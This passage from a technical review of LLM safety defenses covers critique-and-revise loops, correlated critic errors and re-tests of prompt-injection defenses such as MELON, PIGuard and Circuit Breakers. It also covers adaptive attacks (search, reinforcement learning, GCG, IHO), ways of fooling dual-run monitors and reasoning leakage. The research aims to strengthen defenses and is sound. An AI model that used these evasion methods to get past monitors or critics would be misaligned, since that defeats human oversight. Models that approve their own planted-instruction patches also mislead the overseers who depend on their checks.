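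Gallego tested full loops with revision, as did Kim, Yuk and Cho, but both used only static attacks. The multi-turn attack on SafeBehavior reacted to replies from a system that included revision, but we can't tell from its success rate whether the failures came from the checks or from the rewriting.

Separate test results for a critic and a reviser don't show how well the two together resist an attacker who targets both. Suppose a critic misses 10% of harmful drafts and a reviser fails to repair 10% of those it receives. Those rates depend on the prompts each tester used, and an attacker can choose a prompt on which either component does far worse. Text meant for the critic may also help or hinder the attack on the reviser. A tester has to run the attack on the complete loop and record which component failed each time the attack succeeded.

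### When generator and critic make the same mistakes

Two layers of protection sound as though their failure rates should multiply. They multiply only if the errors are independent, and when one model writes and checks, they usually aren't. *SELFDEFEND* has figures for GPT-4 in both roles. From the rates for 100 PAIR prompts, one can work out how often the two roles failed together:

| | Critic catches the prompt | Critic misses it | Total |
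|---|---|---|---|
| Generator refuses | 66 | 1 | 67 |
| Generator complies | 23 | 10 | 33 |
| Total | 89 | 11 | 100 |

If the errors were independent, both would fail on 0.33 × 0.11, or 3.6%, of the prompts. They failed together on 10%. In general, with failure rates p_G and p_C and a correlation ρ between the errors,

```
P(both fail) = p_G · p_C + ρ · √( p_G(1 − p_G) · p_C(1 − p_C) )
```

and here ρ is about 0.43. The critic caught all but one of the prompts that the generator would have refused anyway. Its help mattered on the other 33, and there it missed nearly a third.

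Sharing a model only partly explains why both components fail on the same prompts, because some prompts are hard for any model. When Wang and colleagues replaced the GPT-4 critic with a trained Llama-2 filter, the filter missed 17 of the 100 prompts. Both components failed on 15, compared with the 5.6 expected if their failures were independent. However, the filter was trained on GPT-4's labels, so it may have learned to make some of the same mistakes.

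The correlation also depends on the attack. Against Vicuna with a draft-only critic, the attack aimed only at the generator produced no joint failures. The attack on both models produced 67, which included every harmful answer from the generator. A designer therefore can't use the rate at which two models err together on ordinary prompts to predict how the pair will do against someone searching for prompts that fool both.

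A model can also be lenient toward its own work simply because of where that work appears in the conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate the same code or action both in a new conversation, where it appeared as the user's text, and in a follow-up, where it appeared in the model's own earlier turn. The models tended to rate it as safer and more correct when it appeared in their own turn. In one setting, they were five times as likely to approve a code patch that had followed a planted instruction. Telling a model that it had written the text did not have this effect by itself, and more reasoning didn't reliably remove the bias.

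The bias was strongest when the model had just generated the text, and weak or absent for text by other models or people. Testers will therefore tend to overrate a self-critic if they give it a fixed set of harmful drafts from elsewhere, so they should use drafts that the loop itself produces. Designers can also put each draft in a new conversation before asking for a critique, which takes much less compute than running a second model.

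### What a different critic buys

A critic can be useful even if it is the same model as the writer. *VeriHarness* (2026) notes that a checker may have a narrower task than the writer and different information, such as competing answers to compare. But a different model usually does better. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models on nine sets of problems and measured how much more often an answer was correct once a checker had accepted it. The gain was smallest when models checked themselves, larger within a family of related models, and usually largest across families. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), which used questions about medical images, every checker accepted its own errors more readily than other models' errors, even after adjustment for its general leniency.

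There are exceptions. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tests how well models check difficult mathematics, GPT-5 was worst at catching errors in Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers, not its own. None of these experiments included an attacker.

Using another company's model as the critic doesn't guarantee different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, when random choice would give 33%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they had different makers and designs.

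Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern in recent judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. On a general test of judging, each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three erred together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. On safety-related comparisons, their average accuracy was 71%, their errors had a correlation of 0.60, and a majority vote was right only 68% of the time. Some of the shared "errors" may come from doubtful human labels, which would make good judges look wrong together. When a leading model was paired with a small open model, their errors had a correlation of only 0.07 on the general test. But the small models were much less accurate, so a designer who picks one as a critic gives up some accuracy for that independence.

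A separate critic with private weights makes attacks harder, because text optimized on an open-weight generator doesn't automatically get past the critic too. The attacker has to transfer an attack on the critic from another model or search for one through queries. An attack is still possible if the system reveals which layer stopped each attempt, as the STACK attack showed by defeating layered classifiers one at a time.

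## Large re-tests of language-model defenses

Most of the figures so far for language-model defenses come from the defenses' own designers. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zürich and other organizations published a re-test of twelve defenses, which later appeared at the USENIX Security conference. They fitted their attacks to each defense and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the designers had originally reported attack success rates (ASR) near zero. None of the twelve has the model draft an answer, criticize it and rewrite it, but several work like parts of such a critique-and-revise loop, and one of those runs the model twice.

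### Twelve defenses and one attack cycle

The twelve defenses fall into four families. Three add instructions to the prompt: Spotlighting marks off trusted text with special symbols, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted material, and RPO adds a protective prompt found by optimization. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are filters, meaning separate classifiers that flag suspicious text. Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a hidden test. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and rejects the text if the model fails.

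Nasr and colleagues describe every attack as the same four-step cycle. The attacker proposes candidate inputs, scores how well each does against the defended system, selects the promising ones, and updates the process that generates the next batch. Nasr and colleagues ran this cycle with four kinds of attacker.

The gradient attacker is GCG, the white-box method from earlier sections. The researchers used it only against RPO because they consider gradient methods still unreliable for text.

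In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model writes an input in each of five rounds and receives the defended system's output and a score after each attempt. After 32 such sessions per target, training adjusts the attacker's weights to favor inputs that scored well. The attacker has no safety training and receives the methods section of the paper describing the defense.

The search attacker keeps a pool of past attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes variations on a few of them, and another model comments on each result and scores it from 1 to 10. The graded score matters because a bare "failed" would not show which attempts to build on. Each search could query the system up to 800 times.

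More than 500 human attackers competed online for $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it processed their text.

Eight of the defenses were tested against the search attack on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant handles simulated email, calendars, chat and travel bookings while an attacker plants instructions in the material it reads. The table gives the results for seven of them with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the assistant. The eighth, MetaSecAlign, is itself a trained model, so it can't be combined with Gemini. The static attack is the benchmark's standard template.

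| Defense | Static attack | Search attack | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

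PIGuard was the filter most resistant to attack, but the assistant completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. The two prompting defenses didn't reduce the number of tasks completed, but they gave almost no protection.

The other five defenses did no better. Against RPO, the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded 98% of the time and the gradient attack 96%. The reinforcement-learning attack also succeeded in every case tried against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Against MetaSecAlign, the search attack succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 2% for a static attack. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker got the model to switch to a different task and perform it with more than 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense.

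On another assistant, GPT-5 Mini, the static template succeeded 0% of the time with every defense and with none, so testing only with the template could have made a useless defense look perfect. The search attack succeeded 75% of the time with no defense, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting.

### People against search

Nasr and colleagues compared people and search on 29 scenarios that both attempted. At least one person succeeded on every scenario, while search succeeded on 69%.

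The comparison favors the human participants, because it counts a scenario as broken if any of them broke it. Up to several hundred people tried each scenario, while the search ran only once on each. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The participants' combined 100% is therefore good evidence that the search missed some working attacks, but weak evidence that a typical skilled person beats it. However, nobody told the participants which defenses were in place, so informed people might have needed fewer attempts.

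The share of individual submissions that succeeded is harder to interpret. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was higher with PromptGuard (23.8%) than without it (9.3%), probably more because of who submitted what than because of PromptGuard. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on, MELON cut the share from 11.1% to 0.4%, which would seriously hinder one person with a few tries but not a crowd.

### What knowing about MELON was worth

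*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that a hijacked agent has stopped working on the user's request. At each step, the defense runs the model twice, once with the user's request and once with a neutral instruction such as "summarize this" in its place. Both runs include the material the agent has read. If both produce the same action, the action probably came from the planted text, and MELON stops the agent.

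Write C for the tool calls (actions such as sending an email) in the original run's current step, and H for all the tool calls that the masked run has made so far. MELON raises an alarm if

```
max over c in C, h in H of  sim(c, h)  >  0.8
```

where sim compares the meanings of two calls, so that small differences in wording don't hide a match. The second run roughly doubles the number of model calls.

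Zhu and colleagues tested four fixed attacks on GPT-4o. MELON reduced the average attack success rate from 16.06% to 0.24%, but also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 80% to 68%. Of the 66 attacks they examined that got past MELON on three models, 73% succeeded through what the agent wrote to the user, so MELON had no tool call to compare.

Their paper offers a guarantee for a version with n masked runs, each using a different neutral instruction. If μ is the expected similarity between the original and masked runs during an attack, and θ is the alarm threshold, then

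```
P(attack missed) ≤ exp( −2n(μ − θ)² )     provided μ > θ
```

With μ = 0.7, θ = 0.5 and 100 independent runs, the bound is about 0.03%. But the attacker writes the text that determines μ. If that text makes the masked runs behave differently from the original run, μ drops below θ and the guarantee no longer applies.

The search attack in the re-test succeeded against MELON 76% of the time on Llama-3.3-70B without any description of the defense, because it happened to find text that triggered the harmful action only in the original run. Nasr and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the paper and the code. It soon found text with one set of instructions for a model doing the user's task and another for a model writing a summary, and its success rate rose to 95%.

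AgentDojo's static template succeeded 23% of the time against the same defended model, so feedback and persistence account for more of the increase than knowledge does. From the defender's side, knowledge looks more important, since it cut the share of scenarios in which MELON held from 24% to 5%. Both figures are approximate. They come from 80 scenarios, and the search varies a lot from run to run. (The 23% is itself far above the 0.79% that Zhu and colleagues measured with a similar template on the same model, perhaps because the two tests used different scenarios.)

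*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares uninformed and informed attackers on a larger scale. Each attacker puts a pop-up on a web page to lure an agent into downloading a file, entering a password or granting a permission. The uninformed attacker uses a fixed pop-up, while the informed one knows how the defense works and can revise the pop-up over ten rounds using the defense's feedback.

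The informed attacker succeeded about 92% of the time on average, but that figure overstates the effect of adapting, since the fixed pop-up already worked about 90% of the time on undefended agents and most of the defenses barely affected it. The few defenses that had seemed to work are a better test. SnapGuard, which looks for signs of injection in screenshots, held the fixed attack to a 15.9% success rate on agents that also read a list of the page's elements, but the informed attack reached 80.6%. The attacker was a small open model with 8 billion parameters, so adapting to SnapGuard evidently took no great skill.

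DeAction, one of the defenses, resembles a critique-and-revise loop. It checks each proposed action against the user's task and, if the action doesn't fit, gives the agent feedback so it can propose another. Zhang and colleagues tested it only as a blocker, ending each run at the first objection. Informed attackers raised their success rate from 60.9% to 88.3% on agents that see only screenshots, and from 70.4% to 74.1% on the other kind of agent. With the latter, DeAction also stopped 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages. The correction step, which might have let some of those runs continue or given attackers another way in, remains untested.

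They also retrained one detector on their attack pages. The fixed attack then failed every time, but the detector raised false alarms on up to 76.7% of harmless pop-ups. They did not adapt the attack to the retrained detector.

### What carries over to a loop

The filters in the re-test act as gates that read incoming text. The attacks on them support the fairly general conclusion that putting a second model in front of the first doesn't stop an attacker who can search against both. Calling the second model a critic probably wouldn't change this. MELON reads the attacker's text in two runs with different instructions, and the attacks on it used text that had a different effect in each run. A critique-and-revise loop also gives its generator, critic and reviser different instructions, so an attacker who knows them can try to write text aimed at each role separately.

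However, the 95% figure is not an estimate for critique-and-revise loops. An attacker can get past MELON just by making two runs disagree, but getting past a critic requires the critic to accept a harmful draft that it can read, which may be harder. Revision could also raise or lower the attacker's success rate.

Nasr and colleagues chose the twelve defenses to cover different techniques, not as a random sample, and attacked each with the method they thought most likely to work. They left out "plan-then-execute" defenses such as CaMeL, in which the agent fixes its steps before it reads any untrusted material, because planted text can't change those steps and the attack would fail in most of their scenarios. Such defenses suit only some tasks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a test for CaMeL and other defenses that control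 an agent's actions. In this test, the attacker knows the policy and optimizes against the deployed monitor.

The attackers also had information that many operators don't reveal. In the filter tests, the search received the filter's confidence score as well as its verdict, and several of the reinforcement-learning attacks used the model's output probabilities. Nasr and colleagues set no realistic limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defense could be broken, not how much computation that would take.

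The designers of the twelve defenses do not appear to have published rebuttals. An exchange over an image defense called Sabre shows how such a dispute can go. *fixing 1 line of code breaks Sabre* (Carlini, 2024) corrected a bug in the original test, which reduced the defense's robust accuracy to 0%. Sabre's designers responded by adding a component that their paper had not described, and Carlini changed one more line and broke that version too. They then changed the defense again, and Carlini broke it again.

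### Forbidding one word

A defense can fail because it uses the wrong definition of harmful output, or because it fails to enforce a correct one. Most tests don't separate these two causes. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) separates them by using an unambiguous definition, under which an output is unsafe if it contains the word "purple" and safe otherwise.

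D* is the set of truly unsafe outputs, and D̂ is the set that the defense treats as unsafe. A failure of definition is an output in D* but not in D̂. A failure of enforcement is an output in D̂ that the system releases anyway. In the Purple Problem, D̂ = D*, so every failure is one of enforcement.

Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan generated 3,552 questions likely to elicit the word "purple", such as what color red and blue make, and fine-tuned three 7-billion-parameter models to answer without it. On new questions, all three models avoided the word 100% of the time. The researchers then used GCG, with full access to the weights, to find a string of characters to add to the questions. Adding the string reduced the avoidance rate to at most 3.5%.

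Next they trained the models on ten such strings. The models then withstood 100% of attacks using ten new strings that GCG had found by attacking the earlier versions. That test alone would have suggested a complete success. But when they ran GCG again on the newly trained models, the defense success rate fell to 8.7%, 0.0% and 7.7%. On the third model, the attack worked only after they removed the usual conversation formatting. The training did make the attack harder. On one model, the string grew from 20 tokens for the original version to 300 for the final one, and the search grew from 100 steps to 2,300.

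Defenses that processed the question before the model saw it also failed. One had ChatGPT paraphrase each question, which should destroy a carefully optimized string. It stopped nearly all of the original attacks. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan then wrote the question so that the paraphraser would copy the string unchanged, and the defense success rate fell to between 10.2% and 37.5%. The reviser in Kim, Yuk and Cho's loop failed in much the same way.

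Only output filtering worked. A program that searches the finished answer for "purple" and withholds any match can't fail, however the attacker words the question, because it doesn't interpret the question.

A critic that reads drafts sits in the same place as that program, which is a good reason to check outputs as well as inputs. But its definition of harm is imperfect. Suppose a gate reliably withholds everything in D̂ and the fallback is a refusal. The harmful answers that can still reach the user are then those in

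```
D* \ D̂     (harmful, but not according to the gate)
```

and the attacker's task is to steer the generator or the reviser into that set. More rounds of revision don't shrink it. They may even move answers into it, since the loop keeps rewriting a draft until the gate has no objection.

When the critic is a language model, D̂ isn't even fixed, because the attacker's text can change the critic's verdict.

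The definitions in common benchmarks have serious flaws. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan used the classifier that judges answers in HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, to filter answers to ordinary reading-comprehension questions, and it rejected 64.3% of them. They also took a toxicity benchmark that scores answers with Google's Perspective tool and used the same tool as a filter. Measured toxicity fell to zero for all five models, from as high as 92.1%, with no loss on the reading questions. The scores improved only because the filter agreed with the judge, a problem that also affected the cost-model experiment described earlier.

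### One round or fifteen

A defense may look strong because the test ends too early. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured this effect on undefended models. Their benchmark, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, has 21 scenarios. In one, a model reviews papers and the attacker tries to get a weak one accepted. In another, the model must protect a previous user's password. A second language model plays the attacker for up to 15 rounds. It has the full history of earlier rounds, but the defender starts afresh each time.

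Between the first round and the 15th, the attacker's success rate rose from 0.0% to 7.9% against Claude Opus 4.6, from 0.0% to 9.5% against GPT-5.4, and from 1.0% to 16.8% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it was still rising when the test ended. (The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives a slightly higher range for the 15-round rates, 8.3% to 19.0%.) Fixed rules, not a judge model, determined success from the defender's output, but a broader set of rules would have raised the number of successes from 108 to 152 out of 945.

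More rounds give an attacker more chances to get lucky and more to learn from. To separate these effects, Jain and colleagues gave some attackers 15 attempts with no record of earlier attempts or replies. These attackers succeeded in 0 of 36 contests, while attackers who could see the record succeeded in 13 of 36. In these scenarios, nearly all the benefit of extra rounds came from learning from the replies, so submitting a static list of prompts many times would not have produced the same result.

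Memory helped the defender too. With the attacker's instructions unchanged, a defender that remembered earlier rounds lost 31.5% of contests, while one that started afresh lost 57.4%. The critique-and-revise designs described earlier judge each request separately, so it may be worth testing a critic that also sees the user's recent failed attempts. This wouldn't help against an attacker who can open a new account for each attempt.

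They also saved 62 successful attack sequences and replayed them. The sequences worked again 67.2% of the time on the same model, but only 11.8% on the other models. Prompts that broke one system are therefore a weak test of another. Even on the original system, a single replay would miss about a third of the known failures.

These results are in one respect more favorable to simple defenses than those of the twelve-defense re-test. Adding a paragraph that told the defender to distrust late additions contradicting the main text reduced the attack success rate from 40.7% to 25.9% over six scenarios. Successful attacks fell from 13 of 45 to none in the paper-review scenario, but stayed at 18 of 45 in the password scenario. The attacker had only 15 rounds and was not shown the new paragraph, so a longer or better-informed attack might well reverse some of the reduction.

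### Toward a standard strong attack

Few designers can run a competition with 500 people or train an attacker for each defense. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) object in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* that the attacks by Nasr and colleagues need manual adjustment, closed models and immense computing power. They want something closer to AutoAttack, which anyone can run on an image classifier without tuning.

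Their method is Indirect Harmfulness Optimization, or IHO (an earlier version of the paper called it Indirect Harm Optimization). The attacker is a language model A with trainable weights θ. Given a harmful goal b, it writes a prompt p, the target system M returns an answer y, and a judge h scores the answer's harmfulness from 0 to 1. Training aims to

```
maximize over θ:   mean over goals b of  E[ h(b, y) ]
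where p ~ A_θ(p | b)  and  y ~ M(y | p)
```

Nobody can compute this gradient through a hidden system, so IHO uses comparisons, which require only the system's final answers. It collects many prompts with their scores, trains the attacker to prefer high-scoring prompts over low-scoring ones, and then repeats the process with the improved attacker.

The table gives success rates on 40 goals that IHO had not trained on. Every method could make 512 attempts per goal. The target is Llama-3-8B, first as released, then with Circuit Breakers, then with an added detector that checks both prompts and answers.

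| Attack | As released | Circuit Breakers | Circuit Breakers and detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 60% | 0% | Not applicable |
| PAIR, with a larger budget | 40% | 12% | 0% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 68% | 17% | 10% |
| Inpainting, the untrained starting point for IHO | 50% | 25% | 20% |
| IHO | 80% | 72% | 57% |

Circuit Breakers stopped every GCG attack, but it lowered IHO's success by only about three goals in 40, which could be chance. The detector seems to have helped a little more against IHO. The reinforcement-learning attack by Nasr and colleagues had reached a 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers, but it was tested with different requests and a different judge, and it had access to output probabilities, so the results don't show whether it is stronger than IHO.

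Limbach and colleagues also attacked GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial reasoning model whose operator runs an undisclosed content filter. IHO succeeded on 85.0% of goals, compared with 27.5% for the best alternative they tried. An attacker trained on a different, less protected model succeeded on 92.5%. They suggest that the easier target gave more useful feedback early on. Training on a less protected model might also help against a loop that answers every early attempt with the same refusal, which leaves the attacker with no difference in scores to compare. They also considered attacking OpenAI's models, but OpenAI suspended their account during preliminary tests, even though they had a research grant for such work. Standard evaluations rarely account for the risk of suspension.

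An attack that trains on a judge's scores will learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. To check for this, one of the researchers labeled a sample of the answers that the judge had counted as harmful, without knowing which attack or defense had produced them. The judge had overstated success rates by up to 213%. They then corrected the rates with a formula. If a share q of the judge's positive verdicts is right, and a goal received K positive verdicts, the chance that at least one was right is

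```
1 − (1 − q)^K
```

IHO still did considerably better than the alternatives after this correction. But the formula treats the judge's errors as independent, so the corrected rates are probably still too high for goals with many similar answers. With q = 0.3 and K = 10, the formula gives 97%, but if the ten answers were near copies that triggered the same judging error, the true chance would be closer to 30%.

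Limbach and colleagues called IHO "adaptive" in the paper's June 2026 version but now call it "adapting", because it adjusts to a system's responses without anyone redesigning it for a particular defense. This makes it a convenient first attack to try on a complete critique-and-revise loop, though they did not test one. Its prompts are only 32 tokens long, which leaves little room for separate text aimed at a critic or a reviser. A loop that withstood IHO could therefore still fail against a longer prompt.

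## Experiments on longer and more visible reasoning

A critique-and-revise loop uses extra computation to try to make each answer safer. Reasoning models also use extra computation, to write out intermediate steps before they answer, and an operator can often choose how much. Several groups have measured whether attacks fail more often as the reasoning gets longer, and one has measured what leaks if the attacker can read the reasoning. Most of these experiments use a single model with no separate critic, but they vary the amount of computation more systematically than the published tests of loops do.

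### Scaling the attack along with the defense

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) attacked OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, at different levels of reasoning effort. They did not train the models to resist the attacks. In most experiments they also varied the attacker's resources, so the results form a grid with the defender's computation on one axis and the attacker's on the other.

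Most of the tasks had a clear right answer. In one group, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked block of text, which the attacker could fill with anything. The attacker won if the model answered with 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. In another task, the model looked up a fact on a web page where the attacker had planted instructions to output a particular word.

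One attack filled the block with many examples of the wrong behavior, and its strength was measured by the length of the text. In a second attack, a language model read a description of each failure and tried again, up to 25 times. A third used the model's weights to optimize "soft tokens", the number vectors a model uses internally in place of words. Ordinary users could not submit soft tokens, but these make a severe test.

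At any fixed length, the many-example attack's success rate on arithmetic fell toward zero as the model reasoned longer. On the web-page task, the success rate reached zero in most settings. Longer reasoning also helped against soft-token attacks, but attacks with enough soft tokens still worked well at every effort level tried.

The results for the repeated attack are harder to interpret. Zaremba and colleagues plot its success against the computation the model spent during a run, and a run ends at the first success. If that computation is a total over all attempts, runs that succeed early will have low totals because they stop early, and the plot would slope downward even if reasoning gave no protection. Comparing results across the effort levels that the tester requested avoids this problem.

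A test with human attackers did compare requested effort levels. Forty people tried to make o1-preview violate OpenAI's content policies, without knowing which of five levels they faced, until they had 20 successful prompts for each level. They needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at the middle three and 22.6 at the highest. With only 20 successes per level, the middle levels are indistinguishable, but the difference between the lowest and highest is probably real, though modest. If attempts were independent, someone with 20 tries would succeed at least once about 85% of the time at the lowest level and 60% at the highest.

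### Where more reasoning did not help

When the automated attacker tried to elicit harmful information instead of wrong answers to arithmetic problems, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning effort. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity about what counts as harmful. The attacker usually began by removing any sign of bad intent, after which an answer might no longer break OpenAI's policy, although the grader still counted it as harmful. More reasoning can't settle a question that the policy leaves open. They list four requirements, of which their experiments address only the last: the model must separate instructions from data, the rules must be written, the model must know them, and it must apply them to unfamiliar cases.

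An attacker can also try to shorten the reasoning. This "think less" attack worked well on o1-mini and less well on o1-preview, though an operator could notice unusually short reasoning. At all but the lowest effort level, attacks also succeeded more often on the 5% of inputs that used the most computation than on typical ones. The model may have been stuck in unproductive thought, or difficult inputs may have caused both the long reasoning and the failures. Fortune (2025) reported a study in which attackers padded the reasoning with harmless material, and their success rate rose from 27% with minimal reasoning to 80% or more with extended reasoning.

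The content of a model's reasoning probably matters more than its length. In *RAPO* (2026), a small Qwen model spent a larger share of its reasoning on safety when it refused than when a jailbreak worked, and that share fell as attacks became more complex.

### Newer models

In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model than o1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra, on 560 prompt-injection cases. They trained a small attacking model against an easy target, then a harder one, then Terra at medium reasoning effort. With ten attempts per case, the finished attacker succeeded against Terra 48.4% of the time at low effort, 45.0% at medium and 43.6% at high.

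More reasoning seems to have helped slightly, but a better attacker mattered far more. When two earlier methods were used to train an attacker directly against Terra, it never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from and its success rate stayed at 0%. Someone who relied on those methods would have reported a perfect defense at medium effort. Yin and colleagues didn't retrain the attacker for each effort level, so the small drop in attack success at high effort might disappear against an attacker trained at that level.

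Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, give a reason to expect little from longer reasoning on harmful requests. In four open models, a simple classifier used the model's internal state at the first reasoning token to predict whether it would refuse, with 76% to 88% balanced accuracy. The outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning. Turning reasoning on changed the usual outcome for up to 30% of prompts, but no model became both safer on harmful requests and more willing to answer harmless ones.

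They also re-tested the defense by Phan, Li and Lei, in which a model periodically checks its own unfinished answer. The prompts were fixed, so this is still a static test.

| Model | ASR without the checks | ASR with them | Over-refusal without | Over-refusal with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 86.9% | 6.0% | 6.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 43.5% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% | 32.7% | 38.5% | 70.6% |
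| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 29.8% | 44.9% | 42.7% |

Where the checks stopped more attacks, they also made the model refuse far more harmless requests. Phan and colleagues had seen little such damage on ordinary tasks.

Small experiments on this question can mislead. In the pilot for *Visible Reasoning and Indirect Prompt-Injection Monitorability Across English, Tamil, and Tanglish* (2026), turning reasoning on stopped the attack in four of 12 cases and never helped it succeed. In the follow-up, reasoning stopped one attack and let two others through.

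### Does the model have to be robust already?

To explain such uneven results, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) propose in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* that a model can use extra computation to follow a safety instruction only if it still interprets the attacked input correctly. It is more likely to do so if its training included similar inputs. Extra computation should therefore help most where the model is already fairly robust.

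They tested three versions of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, with different amounts of adversarial training. The attacker had the weights and used PGD to make the model misdescribe an object, for example by calling a soccer ball a cube. To add computation, they put a true description in the prompt, told the model to trust it over the image, and repeated it up to five times. The table gives the average number of PGD steps before the attack succeeded, across 12 image-question pairs.

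| Adversarial training | Pixel limit | No description | One copy | Five copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16/255 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| Light | 16/255 | 18.8 | 24.7 | 27.2 |
| None | 64/255 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | 64/255 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Heavy | 64/255 | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

(At the smaller limit, the attack on the heavily trained model failed within the 100 steps allowed.)

The pattern fits the hypothesis, but two thirds of the heavily trained model's gain came from the first copy, which adds information and an instruction as well as computation. Four more copies increased the gain by another 12.4 steps, but the two averages being compared each have a standard error of 8 to 10 steps.

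A second experiment used 200 images that other researchers had altered to fool different models. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 6.5 points without adversarial training, 9.5 points with light training and 11.0 points with heavy training. McDonald and colleagues count only the last two gains as statistically significant. But the first two gains differ by just six images, and the heavily trained model was as accurate on the altered images as on clean ones (62.0%), so its gain is just the usual benefit of reasoning. Their test on a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model is more convincing, because thousands of tokens of reasoning produced a significant gain only after they had adversarially trained the part of the model that processes images.

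In the re-test of nine image defenses that optimize while they run, the defenses never helped a classifier that was already robust. The re-test measured how many images survived a strong attack, whereas the LLaVA experiment counted the steps an attack needed. The results seem to conflict, but both can hold because a defense can make an attack take more steps without changing whether it eventually succeeds.

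### When the attacker can read the reasoning

OpenAI hid the o1 models' reasoning from users. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) examined whether hiding reasoning affected robustness, using 12 open models and fixed attacks. They forced each model to reason for between 100 and 16,000 tokens by cutting it off at the limit or adding "Wait" if it stopped early.

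Longer reasoning helped when only final answers were judged. The share of prompt injections that the model QwQ-32B resisted rose from about 35% to 75%, and its resistance to attempts to extract a secret from its prompt rose from about 60% to 80%. Its resistance to harmful requests barely changed, as with o1.

Wu and colleagues then counted any forbidden content in the reasoning itself as a failure. By that measure, R1-Qwen-14B's resistance to injections fell from about 90% to below 20% as the reasoning grew longer. Resistance to secret extraction and harmful requests also fell.

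Their explanation is a short probability argument. Let E_L be the event that at least one of the first L reasoning tokens is forbidden. Continuing the text can't remove a token that the attacker has already seen, so

```
P(E_L) ≤ P(E_(L+1))
```

If, in addition, every token has at least a probability p of being forbidden, whatever came before it, then

```
P(E_L) ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^L
```

With p = 0.0001, the bound is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The first inequality always holds, but the second holds only if the risk never drops below p, which is doubtful once a model has recognized an attack and started writing a refusal.

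A leak in the reasoning matters only if the attacker wants the text itself. An attacker trying to extract a password succeeds as soon as it appears in the reasoning, and harmful instructions are as usable there as in the answer. But an attacker who plants an instruction in a web page usually wants the agent to act on it, and gains little if the reasoning only mentions it.

Hiding the reasoning doesn't remove every risk. Some models call tools while they reason, so an attack can cause an action before there is an answer to check. In a simulation of this, a Phi-4 reasoning model's resistance fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning limit rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens. People can also get models to reveal hidden reasoning. In a public competition, participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal theirs at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

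These experiments measure only leakage. Wu and colleagues never let an attacker read the reasoning and use it to improve the next attempt, so visible reasoning could be more dangerous than their figures suggest. An attacker who reads the reasoning could also learn to imitate its style. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) found that models can mistake outside text for their own reasoning when it is written like reasoning, and that attacks succeeded more often when this confusion was stronger.

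For a critique-and-revise loop, the leakage argument is even simpler. If the user can see the drafts,

```
P(some visible text is harmful) ≥ P(first draft is harmful)
```

so an attacker who wants the text does at least as well as against the generator alone, however good the critic is. Each further round can only add to the leak, and a critique that explains its objection in detail may leak something too.

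### Testing a loop at several sizes

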